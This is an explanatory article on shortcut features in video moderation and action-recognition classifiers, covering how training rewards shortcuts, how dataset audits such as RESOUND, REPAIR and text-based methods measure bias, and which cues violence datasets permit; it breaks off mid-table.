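# Shortcut features in video classifiers used for content moderation and how to detect them

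## What a shortcut is and how video moderation classifiers work

A video moderation classifier is a program that scores how likely a video is to break a rule. A harm classifier judges whether the video shows prohibited content such as violence or nudity. An AI-generated-video detector judges whether a generative model made the video. Platforms use these classifiers because people cannot review everything that users upload. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes human reviewers as generally better moderators than automated systems, but full human review as infeasible at platform scale.

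Most current classifiers are neural networks that engineers train on labelled examples. The network learns which properties of the picture to base its score on during training, without engineers specifying them, and it can learn the wrong ones. A network trained to recognise fights may respond to the amount of movement on the screen, so that it flags a dance class and passes an assault with little movement. A network trained to recognise synthetic video may respond to traces of compression software, and fail once someone re-saves the file. Both networks can still get excellent test scores.

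### Target concept and shortcut

The target concept is what a classifier's makers want it to recognise, such as a physical assault. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not the target concept, so a classifier that relies on it fails on videos that contain only one of the two.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gives an example from action recognition, a related task in which programs name what the people in a video are doing. Someone plays the violin on a baseball field, and the model labels the video "playing baseball". The model uses the baseball field as a shortcut for the target concept, which is the action. In the training videos, a baseball field nearly always came with a baseball game, so a network could get the label right without any information about the player's hands. Researchers call this reliance on the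 setting background bias, or scene bias.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of the problem. It uses a toy example of pictures that each contain a star or a moon. Stars are always at the top right or bottom left, moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and moons are smaller. The pictures can therefore be sorted correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A simple network trained on these pictures learned to use location. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

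The usual way of testing a classifier would never have revealed this. Engineers randomly split one collection of clips into a training part and a test part, so both parts contain the same accidental regularities, and all three rules pass the test. Telling the rules apart requires a challenge set, a group of test clips chosen so that the suspected cue appears without the target concept, or the concept without the cue.

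Shortcut learning has an older name, the Clever Hans effect. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a paper on the mathematics behind it, opens with the story of Hans, a horse that in 1904 seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse was responding to signals its trainer gave unknowingly.

### Three classifier designs

The simplest design treats a video as a pile of photographs. An image classifier scores each frame, and the highest frame score becomes the score of the clip:

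S(clip) = max over t of s(frame t)

The safety filter in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) flags a whole video if it finds one unsafe frame. Other systems combine the scores from individual frames by majority vote or by pooling them over time. *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models* (Khatri and Prabhu, 2026) describes these methods as typical for adult content detection.

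Such a classifier can use only static cues, meaning anything visible in a single frame, such as a colour, a room, a uniform or a watermark. It is also order-blind, meaning that it gives a clip the same score whatever the order of its frames. Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in long clips than in short ones, because a long clip has more frames that could be misleading. If each frame of an acceptable clip had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a clip of 300 frames would have a 26% chance of at least one. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors are not independent.

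A clip-level network processes many frames together. Khatri and Prabhu's classifier for sexual content shows the steps, although its input is the compressed internal representation of a video generator, CogVideoX, and not pixels:

1. Small filters slide over the clip in three dimensions (height, width and time), so that each filter responds to a pattern of appearance and change across neighbouring moments. These are 3D convolutions.
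2. Two further stages of such filters coarsen the grid and raise the number of measurements at each point from 64 to 256.
3. An average over the picture area leaves one list of 256 numbers for each time step.
4. A transformer, a network in which every time step can draw on every other, processes the sequence.
5. An average over time and a small output network turn the result into a probability.

A network can process many frames without using their order. Khatri and Prabhu's transformer does not encode position in time, and its outputs are averaged, so only the 3D filters are sensitive to order. The order of events over long stretches of a clip can hardly affect the score.

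The third design is a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The operator supplies frames from the clip with a written policy and asks which rule, if any, the clip breaks. *SafeWatch* (2024) introduced a model of this kind and contrasts it with earlier networks that detected only a fixed list of unsafe categories and gave no explanation. SafeLens, the system of Nahin and colleagues, splits the work into a fast stage and a slower one. The fast stage samples at most one frame per second and runs the frames and the policy through the model. A small classifier then estimates a probability for each category from the model's internal state, while a captioning model describes each frame. If the fast stage's result is not reliable enough, the slower stage reasons in writing over the captions and probabilities before it answers.

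A written policy can draw distinctions that a single "violence" score cannot, but the model's answer may not depend on them. Zhou and colleagues found background bias in vision-language models too, though less than in conventional classifiers. Sparse sampling may add to the problem, because a punch that lasts a third of a second can fall between two frames taken a second apart, leaving the model with only the setting, the postures and the aftermath.

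### Thresholds, false positives and AUC

With any of these designs, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a clip. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable clips that the system flags.

Because every threshold gives a different trade-off, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive clip scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

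Neither number shows what the score depends on. Suppose that rapid movement occurs in 90% of the violent clips in a test set and 10% of the acceptable ones, and that a classifier only detects rapid movement. Its false-positive rate is 10% and its AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.90. On a sports channel where rapid movement still occurs in 90% of violent clips but also in 80% of acceptable ones, the same classifier has a false-positive rate of 80% and an AUC of 0.55.

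### Measuring movement

"Rapid movement" needs a definition before anyone can test for it. The crudest measure is motion energy, the average change in pixel brightness from one frame to the next. For a clip of N frames with P pixels each, where I(t, p) is the brightness of pixel p in frame t,

E = [ Σ over t and p of |I(t+1, p) − I(t, p)| ] / [ (N − 1) × P ]

The sum runs over all N − 1 pairs of successive frames. E measures how much the picture changes, but not what happens in it. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a camera flash that brightens every pixel by 50 contributes 50 for that pair of frames. Two people wrestling in a twentieth of the picture contribute 2.5 if the average change within that area is also 50. E stays the same when a clip is played backwards, because the absolute difference between two frames does not depend on their order.

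Several things change E without changing the event. A panning or shaking camera shifts the whole picture, so nearly every pixel changes even if nobody in it moves. At a higher frame rate, objects move less between successive frames, so E falls. Reducing the resolution averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths away fine texture and sensor noise and generally lowers E. A dataset that takes its fights from shaky phone footage and its peaceful scenes from tripod shots would therefore show a large difference in motion energy between the two, even if the people in both moved equally fast.

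Optical flow is a finer measure. It is an estimate, for each pixel, of how far and in which direction it moved between two frames. Software usually finds it by looking for the displacement (u, v) at which the brightness in the next frame best matches the brightness now:

I(t+1, x + u, y + v) ≈ I(t, x, y)

Optical flow distinguishes a fist travelling left from a crowd drifting right, which motion energy cannot do. It still includes camera movement unless someone subtracts it. Some networks take flow as a direct input. The survey *Deep Architectures for Content Moderation and Movie Content Rating* (Akyon and Temizel, 2022) describes two-stream networks, in which one branch processes the frames and the other processes the flow.

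### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts a network in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. A clip adds −ln p to this loss, where p is the probability the network assigns to the clip's correct label. During training, the clip pushes the network's output toward that label with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore fifty times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, roughly where an untrained network starts.

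Suppose that fast movement agrees with the label on nine clips in ten. Movement is easy to compute, so the network learns it early, and p climbs towards 1 on those nine. They then have little effect on training, before the network has needed to learn the difference between a punch in the face and a high five. The tenth clip, where movement and label disagree, still has a strong effect. But Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that the network tends to overfit to such clips, in effect memorising them, instead of learning the concept that would cover all ten. They report that on Waterbirds, a collection of still images in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, a conventionally trained network reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary test images but 32.2% on the worst combination of bird and background.

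*Gradient Starvation* proves this for a simplified network with two coupled features. The stronger the dominant feature is in the data, the more weakly the trained network responds to the other one. In the paper's demonstration with points on a plane, shifting the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the two classes, led a network to make almost no use of the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard remedies for overfitting did not correct this.

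*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each carried information about the label. When the circle was drawn larger, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied too much on it even when the square was the better predictor. If this result carries over to video, a moderation classifier could rely too much on a setting or a camera movement, which fills the frame, and too little on the blow that makes a clip violent, which may occupy a small patch of the frame for half a second.

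The sheer number of examples matters as well. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, where the large clusters share the shortcut cue and the small ones contradict it. The network learns the directions of the large clusters faster. It also goes on giving them more weight once training has finished. In the simplest case (clusters at right angles to each other, squared-error loss) the size of the weight on cluster k is

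w = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the share of the training data in the cluster, m the distance of its centre from the origin and V the average spread within clusters. With m = V = 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster holding 5% gets 0.05. If V were zero, π would cancel out and the small cluster would count as much as the large one. Real clips of the same kind vary a great deal, so V is not zero.

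Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards the more available cue. This is compatible with the result from Lim and colleagues, because Hermann and colleagues vary how prominent a cue is within each example, while Lim and colleagues vary how many examples carry it. A violence dataset can easily have a cue that is both prominent and common. The proofs cover only simple networks, but experiments on larger ones, again with still images, give results consistent with them.

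### When a cue is legitimate

A good classifier would still use context, because blood, a weapon or a boxing ring is real evidence about a clip. When Zhou and colleagues removed the background and trained a network on the people alone, its accuracy on 50 ordinary action classes fell from 49.9% to 23.5%.

Hermann and colleagues put the point precisely. Where a cue and the concept are correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier relies on the cue to some extent. They therefore define shortcut bias as a difference:

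bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the ideal classifier

The second term can be computed for artificial data, but it is unknown for real video. A practical criterion there is that a legitimate cue becomes a shortcut when the classifier's decision follows it even where it conflicts with the concept. A boxing ring makes punches more likely, so a classifier can legitimately raise its score when one appears. If it also flags a cleaner mopping an empty ring, the ring has become a shortcut. The same applies if it flags a knife slicing onions or fake blood in a make-up tutorial.

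Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on what the rule prohibits. Akyon and Temizel list VSD2014, a dataset of Hollywood scenes with separate labels for blood, fire, guns, gore and fights. Blood is the target concept for the label "blood", so a classifier should respond to it, but it is an unreliable cue for "fight", because surgery also involves blood and some fights do not. For a general "violence" classifier, whether blood is a target or a cue depends on how the annotators interpreted "violence".

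### What a dataset permits and what a model uses

Whether a dataset permits a shortcut and whether a given model uses it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A dataset permits a shortcut if the cue alone predicts the labels well. A researcher can show this without using the classifier in question, by training a single-cue baseline, a deliberately simple classifier that receives only the suspected cue. A model uses the shortcut if its output changes with the cue while the concept stays the same. Showing this requires an experiment on the model itself. For example, *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) renders the same action in front of three backdrops and finds that accuracy stays steady for jogging but not for golf.

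A dataset can permit a shortcut that a model trained on it does not use. In the stars and moons example, the pictures permit a rule based on location, and the fully connected network of Geirhos and colleagues used it. They point out that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut with the same pictures, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. A model may also use a shortcut when its dataset is clean, because a vision-language model has associations from its earlier training that a carefully balanced set of moderation clips may not remove.

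The distinction matters in practice for Khatri and Prabhu's dataset of 11,039 ten-second clips. The violating clips come from adult websites and the acceptable ones from YouTube. The researchers used many kinds of YouTube video so that no single topic would reveal the label, and they kept clips from the same source video in the same split. But any difference in lighting, resolution or encoding between the two kinds of site still correlates with the label in both the training and test sets. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

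Khatri and Prabhu report an F1 score (a combined measure of how many flags are right and how many violations the classifier finds) of 97.29% on held-out clips. A network could reach that score by recognising sexual acts, or perhaps by recognising where a file came from. The footage needed to test which may already exist, because annotators marked when the explicit part of each adult video begins and ends. The footage outside those marks could supply acceptable clips from the same websites, with the same cameras and encoding.

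## How much of action recognition a single cue can solve

A dataset audit measures how much of a dataset one cue, such as the setting, can solve. It compares the accuracy of the best possible baseline using only that cue with chance. Researchers developed the method for action recognition, but it also matters for moderation, partly because engineers often train a network on a large action dataset before adapting it to another task. *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) describes this use of the Kinetics dataset and cites earlier work in which biases from the first training tended to carry over to the new task.

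Three datasets recur in these audits. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, mostly sports and musical performances from YouTube. HMDB51 has 6,766 clips in 51 classes, from films and public databases. Kinetics-400 has several hundred thousand YouTube clips in 400 classes.

He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) gave an early warning about UCF-101 in *Human Action Recognition without Human*. They tested a network trained on UCF-101 after blacking out the centre of each test frame, where the person usually is. The network still named the right action in 47.4% of clips, compared with 56.9% when it received only the centre and 84.3% on whole frames. The background may not explain all of the 47.4%, because the mask left part of a person visible in 29% of the clips. But the network had also never trained on frames with a black centre, and one that had might have recognised more actions from the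 background. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) did retrain a network, using Kinetics clips with all the people masked out. They note that the context in their sample frames is clearly enough to guess "parasailing" or "driving tractor".

### Representation bias

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, turned this kind of experiment into a measure, which they call representation bias:

B(D, φ) = log( M(D, φ) / M_rand )

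D is the dataset, and φ is the representation, the one kind of feature the classifier receives. M(D, φ) is the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only φ, and M_rand is the accuracy of random guessing. B is zero if the feature is useless. The logarithm is natural, so B rises by 0.69 each time the accuracy doubles.

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, a paper mainly about a training method to reduce scene bias, work through the case of scene features on UCF-101:

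1. They start with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that has learned to recognise types of place from Places365, a collection of photographs. It has had no training on actions.
2. For each video frame, they keep the 2,048 numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces. They leave the network itself unchanged.
3. They train a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict the action from these 2,048 numbers.

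This classifier reaches 59.7%, where chance is 1.0%. The representation bias is therefore

B = ln(59.7 / 1.0) = 4.09

Features learned for telling places apart are enough to identify the action in 59.7% of clips. The 2,048 numbers come from the whole frame, including the people, so some of that accuracy may reflect what the people look like.

Li and colleagues stress that finding this problem requires trying several kinds of feature on the same dataset, because the usual precaution of trying a model on more or larger datasets does not reveal it. They also found no sign that larger datasets avoid the problem. Kinetics, the largest of the eight datasets they audited, had the highest B for objects.

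### UCF-101, HMDB51 and Kinetics compared

*RESOUND* repeated the procedure with three networks trained to recognise objects, scenes and attributes of people. The table gives B for four of the datasets. The percentages in brackets are approximate accuracies calculated from B and the chance level.

| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Scene | People | Highest possible B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 4.33 (76%) | 4.09 (60%) | 4.23 (69%) | 4.6 |
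| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 (47%) | 2.92 (37%) | 2.98 (39%) | 3.9 |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 4.51 (23%) | 3.96 (13%) | 4.31 (19%) | 6.0 |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 (9%) | 1.26 (7%) | 1.44 (9%) | 3.9 |

UCF-101 is the easiest of the three datasets to classify from any one of the three cues. Scene features alone give about 60% accuracy on UCF-101, 37% on HMDB51, and 13% on Kinetics-400, which is still more than fifty times chance. Object features give higher accuracy than scene features on all three datasets.

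Static cues can also come from the person or what they are holding. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) give as examples swimsuits for "swimming" and guitars for "guitar playing", though people can swim without a swimsuit or hold a guitar without playing it. Fioresi and colleagues describe UCF-101 and Kinetics-400 as solvable from the background, and HMDB51, whose backgrounds vary more within each class, as solvable from static features of the foreground.

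The figures from *RESOUND* support only part of this. HMDB51 is harder than UCF-101 to solve from the scene, but its score for people barely exceeds its score for scenes, and that gap is wider in both of the other datasets. These figures are inconclusive because all three networks process the whole frame. A network trained on objects also picks up information about the room, which may be why the three scores for each dataset are so close together. Separating the cues more cleanly requires editing the clips, as Li, Liu and their colleagues did to build two test sets, SCUBA for background cues and SCUFO for foreground cues.

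*RESOUND* introduced Diving48, a dataset designed so that static cues cannot solve it. It contains 18,404 clips of competitive dives in 48 classes, which differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the position in the air. Every class has much the same board, pool and spectators, so none of the three static cues gives more than about 9% accuracy. A 3D convolutional network reached 11.5% with 8 frames at a time and 27.6% with 64. Using a longer stretch of movement evidently helps on this dataset, although 27.6% is still poor.

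The team also tried to build less biased subsets of existing datasets by searching for three classes that static features separate poorly. In ActivityNet, a dataset of 200 activities, they found "hanging wallpaper", "installing carpet" and "painting". All three are household jobs, so the setting does little to distinguish them.

### The number of classes distorts the score

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so B cannot exceed log(1 / M_rand), which rises with the number of classes. Object features correctly classify roughly 73% of KTH, an early dataset with only six classes, and 9% of Diving48. The two datasets nevertheless have almost the same B for objects (1.47 for KTH), and Li and colleagues call them equivalent in bias.

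The distortion is worst for moderation datasets, which often have only two classes, such as "violent" and "acceptable". With equal numbers of each, chance accuracy is 50% and B cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A violence dataset that a single cue solves perfectly would therefore score lower than Diving48, which single static cues barely solve.

Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, fix this with a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

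bias = 1 − R / H

R is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that a linear classifier can reach using the feature, and H is the loss of a classifier that uses only class frequencies. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the feature removes.

Take the earlier example in which rapid movement occurs in 90% of violent clips and 10% of acceptable ones, with equally many of each. Without any feature the loss is H = ln 2 = 0.693. A classifier that uses movement can assign a probability of 0.9 to the right label on nine clips in ten and 0.1 on the tenth, so

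R = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

and the bias is 1 − 0.325 / 0.693 = 0.53. Movement removes about half of the uncertainty in this dataset. The older formula gives ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59, which looks negligible beside the 4.09 of UCF-101.

### Removing the easy clips and retesting

Li and Vasconcelos studied how changing a dataset's bias affects a model. They began with handwritten digits, where they could set the bias by giving each digit its own colour. The more reliably colour indicated the digit, the worse a network trained on the coloured digits did on ordinary grey ones, until its accuracy was close to chance. Its accuracy on coloured test digits stayed high throughout.

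Nobody can directly set the bias in real video, so the researchers lowered it by reweighting the clips. Each clip gets a weight between 0 and 1. A linear classifier trains on static features from the weighted clips, then the weights rise for clips it misclassifies and fall for those it classifies easily. These two steps alternate. Clips with obvious static cues, such as the pool table in "billiards" or the parallel strings in "playing harp", end up with low weights. Clips of one person pushing another tend to keep high weights. The researchers then kept the 75%, 50% or 25% of clips with the highest weights, and trained and tested three action recognition networks on those clips.

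To measure how much each network depended on static cues, the researchers compared its accuracy on the reweighted data with its accuracy on a random selection of the same size. Across the three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points for C2D, which classifies frames one at a time, 13.6 for TSN, which here used the differences between frames, and 11.6 for I3D, a 3D convolutional network. C2D was more accurate than TSN on the original UCF-101, but TSN was more accurate once the researchers had removed at least half of the clips.

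That reversal is good evidence that a leaderboard can rank models by the wrong ability, but it may overstate the difference between the networks. The procedure picked out the easy clips using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs. C2D starts from the same kind of network with the same training, so the procedure selects against it more directly than against the other two.

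Li and Vasconcelos also trained I3D on the Kinetics clips of 12 actions and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51. Its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the right clips above the wrong ones, was 61.5% after training on all the clips and 63.2% after training on the least biased quarter. The gain is small, but it came despite removing three quarters of the training clips. Performance tended to rise as the bias fell for only seven of the 12 actions.

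### Describing the video in words

Image features are hard to restrict to a single cue, because a network meant to capture the scene also picks up the people in it. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by converting video to text and removing whole classes of information from the text. A vision-language model describes eight frames from each clip. A language model then reduces each description to a list of objects, to activities ("playing the piano"), or to bare verbs ("playing"). A third model converts the reduced text into numbers, and a classifier predicts the action from those numbers alone.

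The experiment has two versions. In the first, the classifier is not trained on the dataset and picks the action label closest in meaning to the description. Its accuracy reflects common sense, such as the link between a piano and "playing piano". In the second, a linear classifier is trained on the dataset's training clips, so it can also learn accidental links, such as the one between applying make-up and the mirrors and bouquets that often appear in those clips.

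The method covers 12 datasets, six for retrieval (finding the video that matches a caption) and six for action recognition. The table shows accuracies for all the action recognition datasets except HMDB51. The last column gives the share of test clips that can be reliably solved from object lists alone.

| Dataset | Objects, no training | Objects, trained | Activities, trained | Verbs, trained | Solved by objects |
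|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 60.7% | 42.2% | 55% |
| Kinetics-700 | 37.0% | 52.3% | 49.7% | 34.9% | 48% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 24% |
| Something-Something V2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 7% |

For recognizing actions in Kinetics-400, a list of the objects in view is as useful as a description of what the people are doing, and far more useful than the verb. The exception is Something-Something V2, which was designed to have little object bias. Its classes often differ only in the direction of time, such as opening something and closing it.

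Shvetsova and colleagues interpret the gain from training (17 points for objects on UCF-101) as a sign of accidental correlations in the dataset. Such correlations probably explain some of the gain, but a trained classifier also learns how the captioning model tends to word things and what the dataset's makers meant by each label, neither of which is a shortcut.

Frame order made little difference. With full descriptions and no training, the middle frame alone gave 61.3% accuracy on UCF-101 and 39.7% on Kinetics-400. All eight frames in order gave 66.3% and 48.0%, while averaging the eight, which discards their order, gave 66.7% and 46.6%. These results show how well actions can be recognized from still frames, but not how much movement would add, because captions of still frames contain little about movement.

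In the text method, the object list can also leak information about the action, for example if the captioning model hallucinates a ball because the players look as if they are kicking one. In a check of 761 listed objects, people confirmed 87.6% as visible, and the researchers classed 6% as hallucinated.

The results also show how strongly an audit depends on its feature extractor. Object features solved about 23% of Kinetics-400 in 2018, and object lists solved 60.7% in 2025, which raised B from 4.51 to 5.49 for nominally the same cue. M(D, φ) is meant to be the best accuracy anyone could reach with the cue, but an audit measures only the best accuracy its own tools reach. A low score may therefore be due to a weak extractor. An audit also covers only the cues that someone thought to test.

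### What happened to the models

Shvetsova and colleagues then removed from each test set the clips that could be solved from objects alone. To avoid removing clips because of lucky guesses, they required nine versions of the object classifier to agree on the right answer. They tested 30 video models, 24 of them for action recognition, on the full and reduced sets.

Nearly all the action recognition models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. On UCF-101, one model from the All-in-one family fell from 84.5% to 63.1%, while a VideoMAE V2 model fell from 99.0% to 98.1%. On Kinetics-400, the first fell from 66.9% to 42.6% and the second from 85.0% to 71.9%. Losses on Something-Something V2 were a few points at most. Larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones in action recognition but more in retrieval.

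Removing easy clips from the test sets changed some rankings, including the order of a VideoMAE and a VideoMamba model on UCF-101. Not all of these changes are robust. On Kinetics-400, another VideoMamba model led a large VideoMAE model by 78.4% to 75.8% on the full test set but trailed it by 59.1% to 59.3% on the reduced one. Because removing easy clips leaves some classes nearly empty, the researchers also made a reduced set that keeps the original class proportions. On that set, the VideoMamba model led again, by 64.6% to 63.3%.

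The drops do not quite establish the paper's conclusion that current models rely strongly on objects. Clips that are easy to solve from a list of objects may also be easier for other reasons, such as being well lit, close up or typical of their class. Removing them would then lower the score of even a model that ignores objects. The comparison with random selection in *REPAIR* has the same weakness, because it controls for the number of clips but not for their difficulty.

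A high B shows only that a model could use a shortcut on the dataset, not that it does.

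## Simple cues on violence datasets: movement, colour and setting

Early violence detectors deliberately measured movement and colour, because their designers reasoned that violent scenes contain rapid movement, blood and fire. The same cues are an obvious possible explanation when a neural network scores well on a violence dataset, and the old detectors give some idea of how well each cue predicts violence by itself.

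### Detectors for movement, blood and flame

*Violence Detection in Videos*, a master's thesis (Tirupattur, 2016), describes several of these systems. One of the first, by Nam and colleagues, measured the movement in each shot of a film and adjusted for the shot's length, so that short, busy shots scored highest. It detected flames from sudden changes in brightness, and checked the colours against a table of yellows, oranges and reds to avoid mistaking a camera flash for an explosion. It used another colour table to detect blood. Lin and Wang combined scores for movement, flame and blood with a score for the soundtrack. On five Hollywood films, their system found about 90% of the violent scenes, and about 85% of its flags were correct. A system called DOVE sorted pixels into skin, blood and neither, and flagged a scene when the skin and blood areas changed sharply.

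Later methods used movement but not colour. Hassner and colleagues measured how the strength of optical flow changes over time in crowd footage. Deniz and colleagues compared the frequency content of successive frames to detect sudden acceleration. Both methods are fast partly because they don't identify what the people in the video are doing.

Most of this early work used films. Tirupattur points out that action films use conventions such as fast movement and fast-paced sound to create excitement, while videos uploaded by ordinary users do not. A movement-based violence detector that works on films may therefore be detecting a style of film-making.

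Tirupattur also tested movement and blood separately. The movement classifier used the motion vectors that compression software stores in a video file, added up over twelve regions of each frame. The blood classifier started from two collections of web images, one with blood and one without. If B(c) is how common a colour c is among the blood pixels and N(c) how common it is in the other images, then

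P(blood | c) = B(c) / [B(c) + N(c)]

The movement classifier did only slightly better than chance on film scenes set aside for testing, and the blood classifier did no better than chance. The colour formula did pick out bloody areas in sample frames, so Tirupattur attributes the blood classifier's poor result to a shortage of training scenes with a lot of blood. Blood may also be a poor cue for violence, since many violent scenes are bloodless. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

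Tirupattur then searched for the best weights for combining these two classifiers with two others, one for audio and one for the emotional content of images. Movement received a weight of 0.25 for fights and at most 0.05 for each of the seven other categories, such as gunshots and fire, so it seems to be a cue for fighting more than for violence in general. Even for fighting, movement classifiers trained on ice hockey did poorly on films, and vice versa. Differences in file format may explain part of this, because the motion vectors depend on the compression software.

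### How researchers collected the datasets

Six datasets recur in the research on violence detection. The last column of the table is inferred from how each team collected its clips, not measured.

| Dataset | Size | Violent or abnormal footage | Acceptable footage | Cue that may predict the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight | 1,000 clips | Fights in professional ice hockey | Other moments in hockey games | Movement, camera framing |
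| Movies Fight | 200 clips | Fights in action films | Clips from action recognition datasets | Source of the clip |
| Crowd Violence | 246 clips | Violent crowds, from YouTube | Normal crowds | Movement of the crowd or camera |
| RWF-2000 | 2,000 clips | Violence on surveillance cameras | Other surveillance footage | Amount of activity |
| Real Life Violence Situations | 2,000 clips | Mostly street fights | Everyday activities | Setting, type of activity |
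| UCF-Crime | 1,900 long videos | 13 kinds of crime or accident on surveillance cameras | Ordinary surveillance footage | Place and camera |

In *RWF-2000*, Cheng, Cai and Li (2019) criticise Hockey Fight for its lack of diversity, because every clip shows the same kind of scene. This helps when studying shortcuts, because the rink appears in both classes and a classifier cannot use it to predict the label. The classifier can still use movement, as well as framing if camera operators zoom in when a fight breaks out.

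The fights in Movies Fight come from films and the acceptable clips come from public action recognition datasets, so any consistent difference in lighting, editing or compression between the two sources predicts the label. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, every deep network listed scores 100% or just under on this dataset, including one that receives only optical flow. They call the networks overfitted and the dataset no longer suitable. But an overfitted network usually scores well on its training clips and badly on new ones, so overfitting does not explain a perfect test score. A link between source and label would explain it, but staged fights may also be easy to recognise. The dataset is not easy for every method, since two older hand-built features reached only 49% and 59% on the same clips.

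To build RWF-2000, Cheng and colleagues searched YouTube in several languages for phrases such as "real fights" and "violence under surveillance". They cut the results into five-second clips, removed those not from surveillance cameras, and labelled the rest as violent or non-violent. The dataset has 2,000 clips from about 1,000 videos. Because the team labelled the clips after cutting them, one camera could supply both violent and non-violent clips, which would make the setting a weaker cue.

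They also divided the clips into training and test parts by source video, compared the clips' colour histograms (counts of how often each colour occurs), and inspected the most similar 30% by eye. The share of violent clips is nearly the same at every resolution, so resolution can't be a strong shortcut. These precautions don't prevent a difference in activity between violent and non-violent clips, because five seconds of a brawl nearly always contain more movement than five seconds of people queuing in a shop.

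Real Life Violence Situations is more varied but less controlled. *FeatureFool* (2025) describes it as half street fights and half everyday actions, and *CUE-Net* (Senadeera, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists surveillance cameras, films and other recordings among its sources. The two halves could therefore differ in place, camera and type of activity. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) reports that one of the dataset's test videos is identical to an RWF-2000 training video, so anyone combining the two datasets needs to check for duplicates.

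CUE-Net, developed by Senadeera and colleagues, reaches 99.5% accuracy on Real Life Violence Situations, with two errors in 400 test clips. One of the two was a labelling mistake. The clip showed a tennis match but was labelled "violent", and CUE-Net classified it as non-violent. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the network has learned the dynamics of violent actions. The result does suggest that fast movement by two people is not enough to make CUE-Net classify a clip as violent, but a network that recognised the tennis court would have given the same answer.

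UCF-Crime's videos also came from text searches on YouTube and LiveLeak, and *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) mentions that the queries were translated into other languages. According to *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024), ten annotators collected the videos and excluded edited footage, pranks, news reports, compilations and anything from a handheld camera. Excluding handheld cameras should remove camera shake as a cue, but the setting is harder to remove. Each training label covers a whole video, typically one to ten minutes long, so the normal and abnormal examples come from different videos and presumably from mostly different cameras. A network could therefore lower its training loss by learning which places tend to appear in the crime videos.

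### Five numbers per clip

Mittal, Basak and Gautam (2024), in *DIFEM*, provide the closest thing to a single-cue baseline for these datasets, although they present it as a cheap violence detector and not as an audit. Their method reduces each clip to five numbers:

1. OpenPose, a program that locates people's joints, finds 25 points on each person in every frame. The method keeps 11 of them: wrists, elbows, hips, knees, ankles and neck.
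2. For each joint at position (x, y), the method finds the nearest joint of the same type in the next frame, at (x′, y′), and computes a velocity

   v = √( w × [ (x′ − x)² + (y′ − y)² ] )

The weight w is 0.8 for elbows and 1 for everything else. The mean, maximum and variance of these velocities over the clip give three numbers. In each frame, the method also counts how many of one person's joints lie inside the rectangle around another person. This joint overlap is a rough measure of contact, and two statistics of it over the clip give the remaining two numbers. These are the mean and variance in the paper's text, but the mean and maximum in its pseudocode.

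A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 simple decision trees, then classifies the clip. It has no information about the setting, colours, facial expressions or what people are holding. It also has almost none about the order of events, because averages, maxima and variances over a clip do not depend on when anything happened.

The researchers also ran the forest on velocity alone and on overlap alone:

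| Input | RWF-2000 | Hockey Fight | Crowd Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity only (3 numbers) | 91.0% | 92.2% | 89.04% |
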